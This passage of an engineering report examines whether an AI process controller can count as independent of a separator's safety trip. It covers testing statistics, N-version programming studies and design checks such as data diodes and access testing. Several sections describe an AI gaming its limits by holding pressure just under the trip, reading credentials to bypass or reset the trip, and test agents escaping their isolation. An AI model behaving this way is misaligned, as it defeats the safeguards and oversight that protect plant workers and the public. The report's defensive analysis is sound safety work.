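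The guidance describes assessment as subjective and recommends checklists to make it less so. But a checklist written before AI controllers existed won't cover which tool was used to write the trip logic, or whether the AI can log in to the engineering workstation. Assessors can also share the project team's assumptions. Bayer's hazard study team assumed that the interlocks were always active, and an outsider who read only the team's documents could have made the same assumption.

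### How many tests it would take

A plant could try to show independence by testing the layers together. If a function has handled *n* demands without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that the PFD is below *p* once (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> has dropped to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* demands. The separator's demands come about once in ten years:

| PFD to show | Demands without a failure | Years of operation |
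|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The LOPA multiplies the PFDs of the trip and the relief valve, 0.01 each, and so assumes that they fail together once in 10,000 demands. Showing this directly would take 30,000 demands without a joint failure, as in the last row. A thousand identical separators would take 300 years to experience that many demands, and a single joint failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

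A simulator produces demands much faster than real operation does. At ten minutes each, 30,000 demands take about seven months of continuous running. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, accept random testing as strong evidence for PFDs down to about 0.0001, provided that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that testers can reliably tell a right response from a wrong one. Independence is harder to verify this way because a simulator contains only the connections that engineers built into it.

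It is easier to measure the share of control failures that also disable the trip. Whenever a control loop fails, staff would immediately test whether its trip could have acted. If they found no disabled trips in 300 control failures, they could be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. A 1% share would still halve the effective risk reduction of the separator's trip. A site with 200 similar loops, each failing once in ten years, would need 15 years to record 300 failures, or less if several sites pooled their data. The result would apply only to loops like those in the sample.

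### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Testing can seldom show whether systems are independent, so designers often base the case for independence on how they built the systems, with separate teams writing separate programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three programs of mediocre reliability could form a highly reliable system.

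*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the universities of Virginia and California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They couldn't discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

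Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

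They found that some versions failed together because programmers had independently made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line with the reference point in the middle. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. They thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

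Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process without proper rules on isolation, documentation and testing, and that experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also said nobody at UCLA had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

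Knight and Leveson have the stronger case. A NASA-led study at four universities also found that failures weren't independent. It used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. In 2005, another critic, Michael Lyu, described the issue as still "a debatable topic" in a paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

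Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed in 0.07% of cases and a group of three voting versions in 0.004%, an improvement of more than ten times. A designer who multiplied the failure rates as if failures were independent would have expected about 0.0001%, an improvement of several hundred times.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a modern version of the experiment, in which AI coding agents worked from the original specification. It used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs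 cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

In another test, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and less than 30% of it when one model wrote the whole group. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

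All of these experiments used several programs with the same job. A controller and a trip have different jobs, so they may share fewer mistakes. But nobody has measured how many fewer, and both programs depend on the same facts about the plant.

### A simple trip beside a complex controller

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. The problem arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show a PFD of 0.001 or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software.

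Two complex programs tend to fail together because some demands are harder than others. If program A fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so program B is more likely to fail on it too. The chance that both fail is the product of their PFDs plus a term for this shared difficulty. Assessors typically don't know that term and can't easily estimate it.

If B is very simple, assessors can ask a different question: does B have any design flaw at all? Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect" if it may never violate its safety requirement, however many demands it meets. Their argument then takes three steps:

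1. The system fails only if A fails and B fails, and B can fail only if it has a flaw.
2. Assume the worst, that a flawed B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is flawed.
3. B is either flawed or not, whatever the demand, so a failure of A on one hard demand doesn't change the chance that B is flawed. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

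The third step holds if assessors know both probabilities. In practice they have only beliefs, and a failure of A could make them doubt requirements on which B also depends. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for everything that could defeat both systems, including misunderstood requirements:

chance of system failure ≤ C + (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is flawed)

With their example values, this is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00002. If each system had a figure of 0.0001, the product would shrink to 0.00000001, but the total would still be about 0.00001, because better equipment can't bring it below C.

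The values for B are the least certain part. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a chance of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 is credible for suitable software, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a number. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

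Littlewood and Rushby also treat a complex system that runs continuously beside a simple monitor, which fits an AI controller next to an SIS. The accident rate is at most the rate of failures in shared mechanisms, plus the controller's dangerous failure rate times the chance that the monitor is flawed. They leave out hardware faults, so for the separator the trip's PFD of 0.01 has to be added to the chance of a design flaw. The relief valve then stops 99 in 100 of the remaining cases:

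| Dangerous pressure rises caused by the AI, a year | Chance that the trip's design is flawed | Shared failures a year | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | None | 0.000011 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | None | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00021 |

The owner therefore needs to know only how often the AI fails, not how. An opaque model is acceptable in this calculation as long as its failure rate isn't underestimated. Most of the verification effort should go into the trip, which is simple enough to check completely, and into the search for shared mechanisms. A shared failure that occurs once in a thousand years is enough by itself to reach the separator's tolerable frequency.

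The argument fails if the AI can change the trip. Whether the trip is flawed would then no longer be fixed, because the AI could disable it during a demand that the AI itself caused. The argument also fails if the trip is a neural network, since nobody can credibly claim that such a trip might be perfect.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft incident that shows how one line of logic can remove independence. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling fuel transfer couldn't output its commands. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A reviewer of the separator should look for any condition that makes USC-102 wait for a signal from the control system.

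A monitor that works as designed can also check for the wrong thing. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays.

### Routes to dependence that an AI adds

An AI can raise the demand rate without touching the trip, by learning to run the separator just below 50 bar. Companies can detect this by logging how often the pressure passes 47 bar and comparing that with the years before the AI took over. The pressure passes 47 bar more often than the trip activates, so a change shows sooner. Under the guidance to IEC 61511, companies should also periodically review the demand rate, and a rate above the original assumption may mean that the SIF needs a higher SIL. Even a few trips are informative, because if the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance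 of two or more trips in the first two years would be under 2%.

The AI's inputs can also link the two systems. If the AI receives the reading from PT-102, it may learn to keep that reading just under the trip limit. If PT-102 then drifts low, the AI raises the true pressure to compensate, and the true pressure at which the trip acts rises by the same amount. Engineers can test for this in a simulator by changing only PT-102's signal and checking whether the AI moves PV-101. If it does, the two systems effectively share a transmitter, even if the drawing shows separate ones.

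Staff should test access to the safety system as an attacker would. They can log in with the AI's own account, on the AI's own computer, and try to send USC-102 a bypass, a reset and a new trip limit. They should also look for passwords and keys that the AI could read, since an agent could use accounts other than the one its owner intended. A failed attempt shows only that this tester could not get in by this route. Perez recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that their developer had meant to isolate from one another during a test found a way to communicate and reached outside systems.

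Operators can also link the AI to the safety layers that are meant to be independent of it. If the control-room screens show the AI's estimate of the pressure and its explanation of what is happening, an operator who is meant to check the AI may repeat its mistake. A plant can test for this with training drills in which the AI's display is wrong and a plain instrument elsewhere on the screen is right. Supporting the usual PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response with 95% confidence would take 29 successful drills in a row. Staff who expect a trick will do better than they would on an ordinary shift, so the drills are likely to overstate how reliable operators are.

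### When AI writes the control and safety logic

The same AI tool might write the program for PIC-101, the program for USC-102 and the tests for both. Suppose PT-101 and PT-102 each measure from 0 to 80 bar, but the tool assumes a range of 0 to 60. The control program would then hold the pressure at 53 bar while reading it as 40. The trip program wouldn't read 50 bar until the true pressure reached 67, above the vessel's design pressure of 55. The one wrong assumption would both create the hazard and disable the trip. A test that writes "50 bar" into the program would pass, and only a technician who applied a real 50 bar to PT-102 would find the error.

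A program can also be wrong in ways that simple tests don't catch. A programmable controller works in scans, each of which reads the inputs, runs the logic and updates the outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes a program by GPT-4o that should have moved a value along a row of four bits. The program copied the new value into the first bit too early, so it ran through all four at once. The program compiled and finished with the right outputs, but two earlier scans were wrong. In a trip, an error like this could defeat a delay or confirmation step meant to filter out brief false readings.

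*PLCWorld* (2026) tests AI-written programs in simulated plants, where a program's commands affect its later sensor readings. One generated program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then lifts, whether or not the gripper has closed. A shutdown program with the same flaw would command UV-102 to close without checking that it had. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from motion control and material handling, so its results are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in process plants.

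Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, is a stronger check than testing. But *SemaPLC* (2026) notes that it covers only the properties someone specified. If the AI that wrote the program also writes those properties, the same mistake, such as a misread transmitter range, could appear in both.

Complexity is another obstacle. *LLM4SFC* (2025) tested models that generated sequential function charts, a graphical language for step-by-step control, with a limit of six hours to verify each chart. It reports that the main problem for several open-source models was that verification ran out of time, which suggested that their charts were too large and complex. Those models were small, and current ones may write simpler programs. Still, a trip whose logic takes hours to check is no longer simple enough to support the claim that it is possibly perfect.

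The practical check is to record which tool, model version and instructions produced each program and each test, and to treat any tool they have in common as a shared element in the dependent-failure analysis. People should write the safety requirements and test cases from the hazard study, and the tool that generates the code should not see the tests. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* uses a similar separation, withholding its tests from the AI that generates the code. The experiment by Nogueira and colleagues suggests that using a different vendor's model for the safety logic helps somewhat. The separator's trip is a single comparison with a reset, which an engineer can write by hand in an afternoon, so there is little reason to use AI for it.

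### When the model changes after approval

Assessors approve one version of a model, and a retrained version can behave differently on the rare inputs that matter. A model's behavior can also change if staff alter its inputs, instructions or surrounding software, or if a supplier updates a model that runs remotely.

Plants already have a procedure for reviewing changes, called management of change. The US process safety rule requires written procedures for changes to equipment and technology, except replacements that match the original specification. A company would be wise to treat every retraining of a model as a change rather than an exempt replacement, even when the name, inputs and outputs stay the same, because the model's behavior isn't in the specification.

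One automatic check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. The control system can compare the model's hash with the approved one at every start and fall back to PIC-101 if they differ. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the plant can't check the file and has to rely on a contract.

Staff can also check the behavior of each new version by running it through the same recorded upsets and simulated faults as the old one and examining every case in which the two choose clearly different valve positions. They should keep some cases back so that developers can't tune the model to the test. Since the set of cases is finite, a model can pass and still have become worse in situations the test doesn't cover.

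Retraining also resets the operating record. If the company retrains the model every month, no version runs for more than a month. A month without a dangerous failure shows only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 36 a year, whereas three years without one would show that it is below about one a year. The company could argue that successive versions are similar enough to pool their records, but it would have to prove this. A company that wants credit for operating experience should therefore retrain rarely.

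### Evidence that an inspector can see

Physical separation is easier to check than behavior. Behavioral tests cover only some of the inputs an AI might receive, whereas physical separation holds for every input and doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. In the formula of Tantawy and colleagues, a perfectly secured link between the control and safety systems counts the same as no link. However, an inspector can confirm that there is no cable, while a company can only argue that a link is perfectly secure.

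In a hard-wired trip, the path from sensor to valve contains no software that a network can reach. On the separator, a pressure switch could open an electrical contact at 50 bar, cutting the current to UV-102's solenoid valve and letting the spring close UV-102. An engineer can trace the whole circuit with a drawing and a meter. Adding such a switch beside USC-102 would give the separator an arrangement like Sizewell B's, where a simple circuit backs up a programmable one. But a hard-wired trip can apply only simple rules, and it has fewer diagnostics than a modern logic solver, so it still needs proof tests.

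A plant can use a one-way data link, or data diode, to send the safety system's status to the AI. The link typically has a light source on the safety side, a light sensor on the AI's side and an optical fiber between them. Nothing on the AI's side can send light back, so no password or software flaw on that side lets a command through. Staff then have to enter bypasses, resets and limit changes at the safety system itself. Because the link can't carry a request to resend a lost message, the safety side has to repeat its data at regular intervals.

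The evidence goes out of date if somebody adds a connection. A technician may plug in a laptop that is also on the control network, leave a maintenance modem connected, or put a jumper wire across a contact to stop a spurious trip. Numbered seals on cabinet doors, photographs of the wiring and periodic walks through the plant can reveal these changes, but only at the next inspection. On the separator, staff could combine the walk with a proof test. They would disconnect every network cable from the safety cabinet, command PV-101 fully open with its isolation valve shut, apply 50 bar of actual pressure to PT-102 and check that UV-102 closes.

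Wiring can't prevent dependence through the process. Even with a hard-wired trip and a one-way link, the AI could hold the pressure just below the limit, and a plugged connection could make both transmitters read wrong. Finding these dependencies requires the plant's pressure logs and an inspection of the pipework.
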